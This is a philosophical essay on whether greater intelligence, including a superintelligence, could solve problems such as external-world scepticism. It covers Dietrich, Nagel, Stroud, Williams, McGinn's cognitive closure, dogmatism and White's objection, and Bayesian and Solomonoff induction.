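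Dietrich concludes that the five problems are unsolvable insofar as solving them requires ending up with a single standpoint. He accepts that we may be able to explain how a brain produces a subjective point of view, provided the explanation keeps both standpoints, but he thinks most philosophers would not count this as a solution. However, most philosophers who answered the PhilPapers surveys in 2009 and 2020 favoured compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it. Compatibilists keep both the choice and the causes, and they consider the problem of free will solved.

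People can also keep a standpoint while giving up claims they made from it. Nobody can give up the standpoint from which the sun moves across the sky, but people did give up the claim that it moves around the Earth, and they explained the appearance by the Earth's rotation. So Dietrich has to show that the subjective *claims* are indispensable. His reason is that a person cannot be wrong about her own experience, but this covers only how things seem to her. It may be certain that I seem to choose freely, but this is compatible with the objective account. The claim that I really do choose freely may contradict that account, but my experience does not make me infallible about it. His case is strongest for the mind–body problem, where the subjective claim is that experiences exist.

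Barz (2019), in *The Aporetic Structure of Philosophical Problems*, also thinks that philosophical problems consist of claims that are individually plausible but cannot all be true. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that the philosopher's task is to dissolve the problem by showing either that the claims are compatible after all or that we may abandon one of them. The problem about the meaning of life seems a good candidate for this treatment. My life can matter to people now and matter to nobody in five billion years, because these claims are about different times.

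Dietrich's argument also depends on the premise that subjectivity is present even in the most objective view because "consciousness must be present, or there is no perceiving at all". That may be true of people, but it is not obviously true of every intelligent system. Dietrich says that a baseball pitch can be objectively a strike for any perceiver that knows what a strike looks like, even a computer. If an unconscious computer can call strikes correctly, an objective judgement can be made without experience. He could reply that such a computer would not really perceive the pitch, or that it would have to be conscious, but either reply needs an argument that his paper does not contain.

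An intelligent system without consciousness might not find the five problems any easier. It would have no experience of tasting sugar to explain, but it would meet people who say that sugar tastes like something, and it would have to decide how to interpret that claim. The argument about the lens would also still apply, because it requires only a system that builds a picture of the world from its inputs. A ship's navigation program will show the ship on dry land if somebody sends it false satellite signals, whether or not the program has any experiences.

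### Does scepticism have the same form?

Scepticism about the external world is not one of the five problems, but Dietrich quotes from Nagel's essay, where Nagel says that the difficulty of reconciling the two standpoints also arises "throughout the theory of knowledge". If scepticism has the same form as the five, Dietrich's argument would extend to it.

Suppose the subjective claim is "I have hands". From the objective standpoint, one can see that someone with exactly my experiences might have no hands. These claims do not conflict, because a belief that could be false may still be true. For example, I can correctly believe that my lottery ticket will lose while admitting that it could win. Sceptics do not argue that I have no hands, which they would have to do to contradict the subjective claim.

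The claims contradict each other if they are about knowledge. I say that I know I have hands, and the sceptic says that I do not know this. But the sceptic's claim does not follow from taking up the objective standpoint. An onlooker who could see both the woman with an ordinary body and the brain whose experiences match hers would see that the woman's belief is true and partly caused by her hands, while the brain's belief is false. So the onlooker might well say that the woman knows she has hands. To reach the sceptic's verdict, the onlooker would need a further premise, such as that nobody knows a thing unless she can rule out every alternative from her own point of view. Philosophers can argue about that premise without choosing between the two standpoints.

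The standpoints also play different roles in scepticism about the external world. In the five problems, the subjective standpoint supports a claim that the objective standpoint undermines. In scepticism, Dietrich says, the subjective standpoint does not guarantee that there is an external world, whereas an objective view is by definition a view of one. But failing to guarantee something is different from denying it, so again the two standpoints do not contradict each other. Someone could accept everything he says about the five problems and still expect scepticism to have an answer.

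Dietrich remarks in a footnote that the evidence against an evil demon is the same as the evidence for one, since both consist of the "external" world as it appears to us. This is the argument from equal evidence, which does not depend on his account of the two standpoints.

### Assessing all our knowledge at once

Nagel's argument does apply to scepticism, but a natural reply is that we can test one faculty by using others. People check their eyesight by touch and their memories against written records. A superintelligence could do this much more thoroughly, testing each of its faculties with the others. Each test would still rely on something left unexamined, but that need not be the same thing every time.

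Such checks will not satisfy the sceptic, because each one takes the other faculties for granted, and she wants to know whether all of them together are reliable. The Berkeley philosophers Thompson Clarke and Barry Stroud tried to work out what exactly she is asking and whether the question makes sense.

In "The Legacy of Skepticism" (1972), Clarke distinguished plain questions from philosophical ones. He imagined a scientist who tests sleeping drugs on himself and keeps a record. After one dose, the scientist writes that he is now wide awake and knows he is not dreaming, although while asleep he had thought he was awake. This is acceptable as a plain remark in a laboratory notebook, but it no longer seems good enough if a philosopher asks whether anyone ever knows that he is not dreaming.

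The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar contrast between ordinary and philosophical doubt. An ordinary doubt arises against a background of similar things that people think they know, and another fact of the same kind can remove it. If the scientist's colleague wonders whether he is fully awake, she can look at his eyes or test his reactions. She cannot remove the philosophical doubt this way, since she might be part of the dream.

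Clarke also has an example about aircraft, which Stroud discusses in *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism* (1984). In wartime, instructors train volunteers to identify planes from a simple manual. According to the manual, a plane with features x, y and w is an E, and one with x, y and z is an F. A careful spotter sees x, y and z, and reports that he knows the plane is an F. But the instructors left out another type, the G, which also has x, y and z, because Gs are rare and fairly harmless, and teaching people to recognise them would take too long. The spotter has done everything right by the standards of the job, but anyone who has heard about the Gs can see that he does not know the plane is an F, even if it is one.

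A superintelligence could write a better manual, with a feature that distinguishes Fs from Gs. The sceptic thinks that we are all in the spotter's position, but that no manual could help us tell whether we are in a vat. In ordinary life we may have excellent practical reasons to ignore that possibility, as the instructors had for ignoring Gs, but those reasons do not show that we know we are not in a vat.

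Stroud asks what it would take to understand how anyone knows anything at all about the world. The explanation could not rely on any knowledge of the world, because it is meant to explain all such knowledge. A person who explains sight by describing light and the eye, for instance, already relies on knowledge of both. Once she sets all knowledge of the world aside, she has only her sensory experience, which is consistent with her being a brain in a vat. Stroud concludes that if the philosophical question is legitimate, the only possible answer is the sceptic's.

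If Stroud is right, greater intelligence would not help answer the question. A superintelligence would have to set aside whatever it discovered about the world, along with the rest of its knowledge. The more it knew, the more it would have to explain, and it would still have only its own experience to explain it with.

But Stroud's conclusion is conditional, and neither he nor Clarke simply sides with the sceptic. Clarke thought that the sceptic and her opponents both wrongly assume that people can detach their concepts from everyday practice and ask, from outside all practices, whether things are really so. Stroud was less sure that they were wrong, because the philosophical question seems to grow out of ordinary ones. Once the spotter hears about Gs, he will probably agree that he never knew, and the sceptic asks us only to make the same admission about the vat.

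### Michael Williams's reply

In *Unnatural Doubts* (1991), Michael Williams offers an explanation of the mistake. He argues that the sceptic starts from a theory of knowledge that people can do without. Most people assume instead that she starts from common sense and reaches a surprising conclusion.

According to the theory, every belief has a natural rank that depends on what it is about. Beliefs about one's own experience come first, and beliefs about the world must always rest on them. Williams calls the assumption behind this ranking "epistemological realism". "Realism" here means that the ranking is supposed to exist whatever anyone is trying to find out.

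Without the ranking, he argues, there is no such thing as "our knowledge of the external world" to assess as a whole. My knowledge that I have hands has little in common with my knowledge that water contains hydrogen or that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. People acquire and defend these pieces of knowledge in different ways. The sceptic groups them together because she thinks they all rest on the same foundation of experience. If they do not, there is no general answer to whether they are justified, just as there is no general answer to what causes the things that happen on Wednesdays.

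In Williams's view, what needs support depends on the inquiry. A historian who wants to know whether a letter is genuine can investigate its ink, paper and handwriting. She has to take it for granted that the world existed before she was born. If she starts to doubt that, she has not become a more careful historian. She has stopped doing history and started doing something else. (Williams owes a good deal here to Ludwig Wittgenstein.)

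So he thinks the sceptic has discovered only that nobody has knowledge of the world while engaged in her kind of reflection. This is much less alarming than her conclusion that nobody ever has it. In his view, that conclusion doesn't follow, because the reflection itself suspends the knowledge she is testing for.

The obvious objection is that the sceptic's question does not seem to need a theory. Many teenagers wonder whether life is a dream, and few of them have views about the ranking of beliefs. A defender of Stroud can add that the ranking comes at the end of the sceptic's reasoning. The sceptic first notices that the woman could not tell her situation from the brain's, and only then concludes that she has only her experience to go on.

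Williams replies that if the woman could not tell the two situations apart, it follows that her experience is the same in both, but not that her evidence is. That would follow only if evidence consisted solely of experience, which is the theory in question. Her evidence might include the fact that she has hands, which is evidence the brain cannot have. The argument for scepticism in the opening section used this premise when it assumed that experience was the only evidence either of them had. Williams seems right that the premise is a piece of theory, although it may still be true.

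If Williams is right, scepticism does not come with having a point of view. A superintelligence would face the sceptic's question only if it accepted the ranking, and it might see more clearly than we do whether to accept it. If he is wrong and the demand is legitimate, no intelligence could meet it. But whether the demand is legitimate is a question about premises and concepts, and better reasoning might well answer that question even if it could not meet the demand.

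### Problems that are merely old and hard

The fact that nobody has solved a problem doesn't show that it is perspectival, though even Nagel comes close to assuming it does. The Dublin Review of Books' *problems problems* quotes a passage in which he considers whether philosophical problems have no solutions, and says "I suspect this is true of the deepest and oldest of them".

A problem's age is poor evidence that it comes from having a point of view. The ancient Greeks wanted to know how to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible, because of a property of the number π that has nothing to do with anyone's point of view. Andrew Wiles proved Pierre de Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it. A traveller who cannot find her position on a map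 has a problem that does depend on where she is, but a signpost may solve it in a minute.

A better test is to find the step in the argument that depends on the thinker having a standpoint, and check whether it holds for a different thinker. If it fails for a thinker with other senses, a larger memory or new concepts, the problem comes from a human limitation. The sceptic's step is that the thinker has only its own experience or inputs to go on. Changing the thinker does not remove that step, though Williams may be right that it is false for everyone.

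Free will is a different case, because the argument that divided van Inwagen and Lewis has no premise about anyone's point of view. Its premises are about the laws of nature, the distant past and what people are responsible for. Dietrich counts free will as a clash between the view from inside and the view from outside, and it can certainly feel like one, but if one of these premises is false, a good enough reasoner could find out which without reconciling the two views.

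## Problems that come from human limits

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks human beings are in much the same position with many philosophical problems as armadillos are with arithmetic, which is beyond them although there is nothing mysterious about it. If he is right, Nagel was wrong that these problems come with every point of view, and a mind built differently from ours might find them easy.

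### Cognitive closure

McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if that mind cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but this does not make electrons any less real.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which systematically elude them. McGinn (1993), in *Problems in Philosophy*, draws partly on this distinction and adds illusions and issues. An illusion is a confused question, which suggests a kind of answer that does not exist. An issue is a question, typically about ethics or politics, that people can dispute but no scientific theory could answer. Whether something is a problem or a mystery depends on who is asking, and two species might each find the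 other's mysteries easy.

A mind can understand a question and still be unable to grasp the answer. McGinn imagines a mind that works as Hume thought ours do, with ideas that are all copies of things it has perceived. It might notice that heating a gas in a sealed container raises the pressure, and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of a molecule. Torres (2014), in *Transhumanism and Philosophy*, contrasts this limit with that of a dog, which cannot even ask what a quark is.

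McGinn also has a parable about people who cannot conceive of empty space inside an object. They see that things can be squeezed and cut up, but they can never work out how this is possible. The answer is elementary atomic theory, but they would see the question as a deep philosophical problem, and some might decide that compression was a miracle.

His main real example is consciousness. The 1989 argument goes roughly like this:

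1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, since brain states cause conscious states and there are no miracles.
2. Introspection cannot reveal this property, because it shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain.
3. Perception cannot reveal it either. The senses show us things arranged in space, and no spatial arrangement would make it clear why a brain has experiences.
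4. We cannot infer it from what we perceive, because physical observations only ever call for physical explanations.
5. We have no other way to form a concept of it, so we are closed to it.

The fourth step looks weak. Researchers who study consciousness have both brain scans and people's reports of their experiences, and they could introduce a new concept to explain why the two are correlated. Even if physical observations alone never require such a concept, physical observations combined with these reports might.

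In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn extends the diagnosis to most of philosophy. He calls the result transcendental naturalism. It is naturalism because he thinks there is nothing strange or supernatural about the things that puzzle philosophers, and transcendental because he thinks the explanations are out of our reach.

McGinn's account of what goes wrong is the CALM conjecture, short for "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings". *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) explains it as the idea that people understand a thing by finding its basic elements and the laws by which they combine. This method works very well for water, because once you know how the molecules move and attract each other, you can see why water flows. It also works for much of chemistry and biology. But McGinn thinks that an experience is not made out of brain cells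 in the way that a puddle is made out of molecules, and that the method also fails for the self and free will.

A creature could easily mistake a limit of its own mind for a fact about the world. In *The Problem of Philosophy*, McGinn (1994) gives Chomsky's example of grammar, which small children learn with hardly any effort even though it is as complicated as advanced physics. Grammar seems simple because human minds are suited to it. By the same reasoning, consciousness may seem profound only because human minds are not suited to understanding it.

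### Any thinker, or only thinkers like us?

*There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (Dietrich 2011) compares Nagel's and McGinn's reasons for expecting philosophers to go on failing. Nagel thinks any conscious being with intelligence like ours will get stuck as soon as it takes up philosophy, because it will have both a subjective and an objective standpoint. McGinn thinks we get stuck because of limits particular to human minds, so aliens might find free will easy to understand, just as English is easy for us but not for dogs.

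Dietrich points out that such aliens could not prove McGinn right and Nagel wrong just by handing over the solutions, because on McGinn's own theory we would not understand the solutions, any more than a dog would understand how a factory makes its toys. At best we might have indirect evidence, for instance if aliens from different planets who had never met all gave the same answer.

Dietrich sides with neither of them. He agrees with Nagel that philosophical problems come from clashing points of view, but thinks the clash need not be between the subjective and the objective. For example, philosophers used to say that a wooden desk could have been made of ice. Saul Kripke asked them to think about this very desk, and argued that a desk made of ice would have been a different desk. The older view later regained support, and Dietrich concludes that each position is right from its own point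 of view.

Dietrich expects philosophy's problems to outlast human beings, because he thinks that any powerful intelligence has a point of view. Such intelligences may exist long after we have gone, whether they evolve elsewhere or we build them. He writes that "if points of view still exist, then so will philosophy", meaning the same philosophy with the same problems.

This conclusion depends on using "point of view" much more loosely than Nagel does. His sense concerns being a subject, which nobody can stop being, while the looser sense includes opinions that people can change, such as what they think about a desk. If every difference of approach counts as a point of view, then scientists have different points of view too, and they still settle questions. Dietrich replies that scientific points of view belong to one family and cooperate in the long run, but he admits that it is hard to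 say what makes them a family. Until someone explains that, we can't rule out that better philosophers' points of view would cooperate too.

### Could there be concepts we can't have?

Nagel accepts that human minds have limits. In his 1986 book he observes that somebody with a permanent mental age of nine will never understand general relativity. He then imagines a world in which everyone is like this, and one inhabitant wonders whether there are truths that nobody like him could ever understand. There would be such truths, although he could not give an example. Nagel thinks we should take the same possibility seriously in our own case, since there could be beings who are to us as we are to the permanent nine-year-olds.

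Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the idea of wholly alien concepts makes no sense. If two groups had entirely different concepts, neither could translate the other's language. But if we could not translate anything a creature uttered, we would have no reason to think it was speaking a language. So we could translate anything we could recognise as a language. If Davidson is right, a superintelligence with an answer to the sceptic could express it in English.

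Walker, in *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*, replies that translation may work in only one direction, a possibility that Davidson says in passing he will neglect. An adult can translate everything a five-year-old says, but the five-year-old's language cannot express everything an adult says. The same might be true of us and a superintelligence. We would have good reason to think that it spoke a language, because it could talk to us in ours. Nagel makes a similar reply with his nine-year-olds. One of them could use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that nothing is beyond their understanding.

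Walker adds that language may not be the most powerful way to communicate. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, and stand up and look in the grass when they hear the snake call. These calls carry information, but nobody could translate quantum physics into them. A "hyperlanguage" might be as far beyond English as English is beyond the alarm calls, even if Davidson is right that people can translate every language into every other.

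The replies to Davidson show that there could be concepts beyond us, but not that we need any of them for philosophy. Languages also grow. Nobody could have explained relativity in medieval English, but people later added the words and the mathematics, which students now learn in a few years. It is hard to know whether we are like an ordinary five-year-old, who will eventually understand what the adults were saying, or a permanent nine-year-old, who never will.

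### Building better philosophers

In 2002, Walker proposed that if philosophy is too hard for us, we should consider creating beings as far above us in intelligence as we are above apes, and letting them do the philosophy. He calls this "inflationism", in contrast to the "deflationary" view that philosophers should settle for more modest aims. Nagel had written that his problems seemed to need "an order of intelligence wholly different from mine", and Walker's proposal in effect takes this literally.

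Walker proposes specific ways to create greater intelligence. An ape the size of a human would have a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres, while ours are about 1,300. His testable hypothesis is that a primate with a brain of 2,200 cubic centimetres would exceed us in intelligence by as much as we exceed chimpanzees. Biologists had already given frog embryos larger brains by inserting RNA from a single gene. Alternatively, people could breed for intelligence or build intelligent computers, and he cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction that robots would match human intelligence by about 2040. Walker grants that a brain's organisation may matter more than its size, and he leaves open whether any of this would be ethical.

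In *The Future of Philosophy is CYBORG* (2020), Torres argues that most philosophers today would do better to work on technology for enhancing minds than on the problems themselves. Torres thinks an enhanced mind might use concepts that we are unable to form. Even without them, it could remember everything humanity has found out, which no single scholar can do, and see how it all fits together. The article compares these philosophers to a man who spends years lifting weights but still cannot move a one-ton boulder, when he should have built a crane.

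Walker and Torres both cite McGinn, but his theory gives them less support than one might expect. McGinn distinguishes problems that are closed only to some minds from problems that are closed to every possible mind. He thinks most are of the first kind but leaves open which kind the mind–body problem is. He says in a footnote that our descendants will still be stumped by it, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form their concepts from perception and introspection. Walker's primate with the enormous brain would presumably form its concepts that way too.

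According to McGinn, we would need a mind that could think about brains without relying on looking at them, and about experiences without relying on having them, much as we think about numbers. He says we can "just about" make sense of such a mind. An artificial system need not be built like a brain, so it might come closer than a primate with a bigger brain would. But if it learned its concepts from human writing, it may also have picked up our biases.

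This also undermines the comparison with Ted. Ted's muscles supply force, and a crane supplies more of it. If McGinn is right, philosophers need a different kind of ability, not more of the kind they already have. Another difference is that Ted can see whether the boulder has moved.

### Does failure show that we are closed to the answers?

The main evidence for closure is that philosophers have failed to solve these problems for so long. Dietrich illustrates this by imagining Aristotle at a modern university. Aristotle faints in a physics lecture, shocked to learn, among other things, that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Then, in a metaphysics class, he knows exactly what the professor is talking about and raises his hand to correct some mistakes.

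McGinn lists the signs that would suggest an intellectual incapacity:

- People make no progress over many generations, and the subject is not unusually complicated or remote.
- They feel a kind of mental cramp, as if they lacked the concepts even to get started.
- The same unsatisfactory options keep coming back.
- People are tempted to conclude that the question was never a real one.

He thinks large parts of philosophy show these signs, but he does not claim that the signs prove closure. In 1989 he had called the history of failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

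One of McGinn's own examples shows why a long history of failure doesn't prove that a problem is beyond human understanding. John Locke thought that nobody would ever understand what makes matter solid, and that trying to explain it was like talking to a blind man to cure him. At the end of the seventeenth century, Locke could have pointed to two thousand years of failure. McGinn concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

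Another of McGinn's comparisons weakens his case. He says that people who think we could fly if only we flapped our arms in the right way are refusing to look at the evidence. He is right that flapping our arms won't work, but people do fly in aeroplanes, so this bodily limit did not restrict what we could achieve with tools.

Vlerick and Boudry make a similar case about minds. They distinguish being unable to produce a true theory of something from being unable to grasp it, meaning to find it intuitive. Physicists may never be able to picture how a particle can be in two places at once, but they can write down the equations and predict what it will do. McGinn concludes from how baffling consciousness is that we could not produce a true theory of it. Vlerick and Boudry argue that this bafflement shows at most that we could not grasp the theory.

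Vlerick and Boudry also cite Daniel Dennett, who complained that McGinn hardly mentions the new concepts that scientists have made available, though anyone who sets limits to our powers ought at least to look at them. Following Uriah Kriegel, they suggest that the problems may be badly stated in common-sense terms, so that there is nothing for a theory to explain. What people can grasp also changes. Most people once found it absurd that the earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space. Dennett thinks well-chosen thought experiments can stretch our intuitions further.

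Vlerick and Boudry are a little unfair to McGinn, whose 1989 argument is partly about how people acquire concepts and not only about how baffled they feel. But Vlerick and Boudry are right that McGinn would need to rule out every future scientific theory of consciousness, and he does not come close.

Collaboration can also overcome the limits of individuals. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, fills thousands of pages written by around a hundred mathematicians, and hardly anybody has read all of it. The collaboration worked because specialists could check each part separately.

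It is less clear that these methods would help with scepticism. Experiments give physicists reason to trust equations they cannot picture, but no experiment could favour the ordinary world over one in which we are brains in vats with exactly the same experiences. Somebody who asks where the sceptic's argument goes wrong also wants to understand the mistake, and a correct answer that nobody could grasp would not give her that understanding, even if there were some way to check it.

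### Is scepticism a missing concept?

McGinn applies his theory, transcendental naturalism, to consciousness and also devotes a chapter to knowledge. On this view, a subject is real and natural, but humans cannot explain it. For knowledge, this means that people really do know about the world and that there is an unmysterious explanation of how they do, but that no human can find it. The sceptic would then be wrong, but no human could tell her why, although a very different kind of mind might.

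This is harder to defend for knowledge than for consciousness. McGinn can say that something must explain consciousness, because consciousness obviously exists. But the sceptic denies that we have knowledge of the world, so anyone who assumes that there is such knowledge to explain is already assuming that she is wrong.

Scepticism also doesn't seem to come from a missing concept. Walker distinguishes doubts about whether we can justify a theory from doubts about whether we can even conceive of the right one. Suppose the big bang theory and the steady state theory are the only theories of the universe worth considering. A sceptic of the first sort says the evidence for the big bang may be misleading, perhaps because a demon planted it. A sceptic of the second sort says the truth may be some third theory, far too complicated for humans to conceive. External-world scepticism is of the first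 sort, because we understand both the ordinary world and the vat, and the sceptic says we cannot tell which we are in.

Scepticism shows some of the signs on McGinn's list. Philosophers have long failed to agree on an answer, the same replies keep coming back, and some philosophers suspect, as Clarke did, that something is wrong with the question. But the mental cramp is missing. Many people cannot imagine what a solution to the problem of consciousness would look like, whereas scepticism has at least half a dozen candidate solutions. Most of these would explain clearly what is wrong with the sceptical argument if they were true, but philosophers disagree about which of them, if any, is true.

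This does not rule out a missing concept, because the people who cannot conceive of gaps inside objects also understand their question. Some concept of knowledge or evidence might answer the sceptic's argument, as the sum of an infinite series answered Zeno's. If the comparison held, people might be able to learn the missing concept, just as students now learn about infinite series at school.

Some limits on knowledge do not depend on how a mind is designed. Vlerick and Boudry point out that nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, and that an alien in our place could not either, however intelligent it was. They do not count this as cognitive closure. If the sceptic is right that every thinker has only its own experience to go on, scepticism is more like this limit than like an armadillo's difficulty with arithmetic.

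McGinn takes a similar view in *Epistemology As Metaphysics*, an essay on his website, where he says that scepticism "reflects the logical arrangement of facts". Facts about our experience do not entail facts about the world, and more intelligence cannot change that. But he adds that things would be different if our reasons for belief included the facts themselves, a possibility that Michael Williams also left open. Whether our reasons can include those facts is a question about what evidence is, and nothing suggests that humans lack the concepts to answer it.

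## What evidence and computing power can settle

A thinker with none of the limits that McGinn blames for our failures would see every consequence of its beliefs and never miscalculate. Statisticians and philosophers have a standard model of such a thinker, called Bayesianism. It is useful for thinking about scepticism because it separates what the thinker assumed beforehand from what it learns from evidence.

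A Bayesian thinker starts by giving each hypothesis a prior probability. The likelihood of a piece of evidence under a hypothesis is how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. If a coin is fair, for example, the likelihood of heads is a half.

There are two ways to work out the probability that a hypothesis H and some evidence E are both true. One is to multiply the prior of H by the likelihood of E. The other is to multiply the overall probability of E by the probability that H has once the thinker learns E. The two answers must be equal, which gives Bayes' rule:

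P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

P(E) is usually hard to calculate, because it depends on every hypothesis that might produce the evidence. But it is the same whichever hypothesis we are considering. So if we write the rule once for the ordinary world and once for the vat, and divide the first by the second, P(E) cancels out:

P(ordinary given E) ÷ P(vat given E) = [P(ordinary) ÷ P(vat)] × [P(E given ordinary) ÷ P(E given vat)]

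The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so E can change the thinker's odds between the ordinary world and the vat only through that ratio.

### A clumsy vat and a perfect one

Imagine first a vat whose computer is bad at shadows and gets them wrong half the time. A thinker checks a shadow and finds that it falls where it should. This was certain to happen in the ordinary world and had a probability of a half in the vat, so the odds in favour of the ordinary world double. After ten correct shadows they have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A thinker who had started at a thousand to one in favour of the vat would now think the two about equally likely, and after another twenty correct shadows it would favour the ordinary world by about a million to one. (This assumes that the computer's errors are independent. If it either gets every shadow right or gets every shadow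 wrong, checks after the first add nothing.)

Greater intelligence would help a great deal if we were brains in a vat and the simulation had detectable flaws. A better thinker would notice faults that people miss, and could look for the test on which the vat hypothesis and the ordinary one differ most. It could also get more out of old data. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc a century faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity gives this figure. He needed only a new hypothesis and a difficult calculation of what it predicted, because the observations of Mercury had already been made.

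If the vat copies ordinary experience exactly, the two hypotheses are empirically equivalent, and the likelihood ratio is 1 for every observation. A thinker who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the ordinary world will therefore still be at 99 to 1 after a million observations. A second thinker who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the vat will stay there too. Sharing all their data and checking each other's arithmetic would not bring them any closer to agreement.

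More computing power would not help, because there is no difficult calculation to do. The sceptic stipulates that a brain in a vat would have the same experiences as someone in the ordinary world, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1.

A theorem in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that as data come in, a Bayesian thinker's predictions will almost certainly approach the true probabilities, as long as the thinker gave the true hypothesis some weight at the start. Given enough data, two thinkers who both meet this condition will therefore come to predict the same things. But the thinkers who disagree about the vat already predict the same things, and their disagreement is about what causes the observations, which the theorem does not cover.

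### Evidence that makes a fake more likely

Some philosophers hold a view that Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, calls dogmatism. According to this view, when it looks to you as if there is a hand in front of you, you have some justification for believing that there is, unless you have a reason for doubt. You do not first need a reason to think that your eyes are reliable or that you are not in a vat. Pryor offers dogmatism as a diagnosis of the sceptic's mistake, not as a proof that she would accept.

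If you are justified in believing that you see a hand, you can apparently conclude that it is not a fake. White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, objects that the experience cannot support this conclusion. He uses "fake" to mean anything that looks just like a hand but isn't one, such as a perfect plastic replica.

Suppose that before I look, I give a probability of 0.01 to there being a fake hand at the end of my arm. If there is one, I am certain to have the experience of seeing a hand. If there isn't, I might see a real hand or something else, such as a hook, so I give the experience of seeing a hand a probability of 0.5. I look, and seem to see a hand. This nearly doubles the probability of a fake, to 0.01 × 1 ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 0.02.

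The same thing happens with ordinary objects. A tray holds 200 stones, and I pick one at random and see that it is red.

| Stone | Number on the tray | Probability before looking | Probability after seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 99 | 49.5% | 98% |
| Sapphire | 99 | 49.5% | 0% |
| Red glass | 2 | 1% | 2% |

Seeing red makes both ruby and glass more likely, because it rules out the sapphires. But the odds of ruby to glass stay at 99 to 2. If I become confident that I am holding a ruby, it is partly because I already knew that the tray contained very little glass.

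The same goes for hands. The probability that I am not looking at a fake hand has fallen from 99 to 98 per cent. If I am seeing a real hand, I am not looking at a fake, so I cannot be more than 98 per cent confident that I am seeing a hand. So if I end up 98 per cent confident of seeing a hand, I must have been even more confident beforehand that I would not be looking at a fake, and I cannot have got that earlier confidence from the experience.

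White's argument does not refute the entailment principle, because after I look, I am still at least as confident that the stone is not glass as that it is a ruby. But evidence for a claim need not be evidence for everything the claim entails. The stone's redness counts against "it is not glass", even though it supports "it is a ruby", which entails "it is not glass". *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025), a teaching handout on White's paper, gives the example of somebody who argues that a painting cannot be a perfect forgery of the Mona Lisa because it looks like the Mona Lisa.

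Jehle and Weatherson (2012) point out in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty* that the objection applies to some reliabilists as well as to dogmatists. These reliabilists think that a person can learn from her eyes as long as they are reliable, even if she has no reason to think they are.

Moretti, in *In defence of dogmatism*, replies that White's calculation uses the wrong evidence, namely the belief "it appears to me that this is a hand". On Pryor's view, the experience itself provides the justification, and it represents the world as containing a hand, not how things appear. Moretti argues that the experience can therefore have a different justifying force from the belief about it. This may well make dogmatism consistent with Bayes' rule, but it remains unclear why an experience that both a hand and a fake would produce should count in favour of the hand.

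In Richard Jeffrey's version of Bayesianism, an experience can directly change the probability of "this is a hand" without making any statement about appearances certain. In *Not So Phenomenal!*, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio find problems for a close relative of dogmatism in both this version and the standard one.

The fake is still unlikely, at 2 per cent. The sceptic also gains nothing by tailoring her story to the evidence afterwards. Suppose that each of ten observations could have gone either way, and that a vat hypothesis predicts all ten results exactly. Ten doublings would turn odds of 1 to 99 into 1,024 to 99. But this hypothesis is only one of 1,024, each predicting a different sequence. If the thinker divides the vat's prior equally among them before looking, the one that turns out to be right starts with only 1/1,024 of it, which cancels out the ten doublings.

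### A model of unlimited computing power

The thinkers so far have compared only a few hypotheses. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a way of learning from data that considers every hypothesis a computer could express. It works like this:

1. Write everything observed so far as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and consider all the programs it could run.
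3. Give each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin ten times.
4. Throw out every program whose output does not begin with the observed string.
5. Predict the next bit by adding up the weights of the remaining programs that output a 1 next, and comparing this with the total for those that output a 0.

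*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) defines the prior probability of a string x as M(x), the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x, where ℓ(p) is the length of p. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) ÷ M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose the observations so far are 01010101. One program prints 01 for ever. Another prints 01 four times and then prints only 1s. If the second program needs 10 more bits to specify when to change, the first has 1,024 times its weight, so a thinker considering only these two programs would be almost certain that the next bit is a 0. Both programs fit the data perfectly, so the thinker has not proved that the pattern will continue, and its confidence comes entirely from the rule that gives shorter programs more weight.

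No real machine, however fast, could carry out Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, adapted from Hilary Putnam, that no predictor a computer can run will learn every pattern a computer can produce. For any such predictor, a computer can produce a sequence that the predictor will never learn. It does this by running the predictor and always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most a half. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because it is impossible to compute. This makes it a generous model of a superintelligence, since any real one would have less computing power.

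The method predicts very well. According to Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, if some program produces the observations with no randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest such program. The method therefore eventually stops making mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it also solves old puzzles about evidence, such as why a white shoe does not seem to support the claim that all ravens are black.

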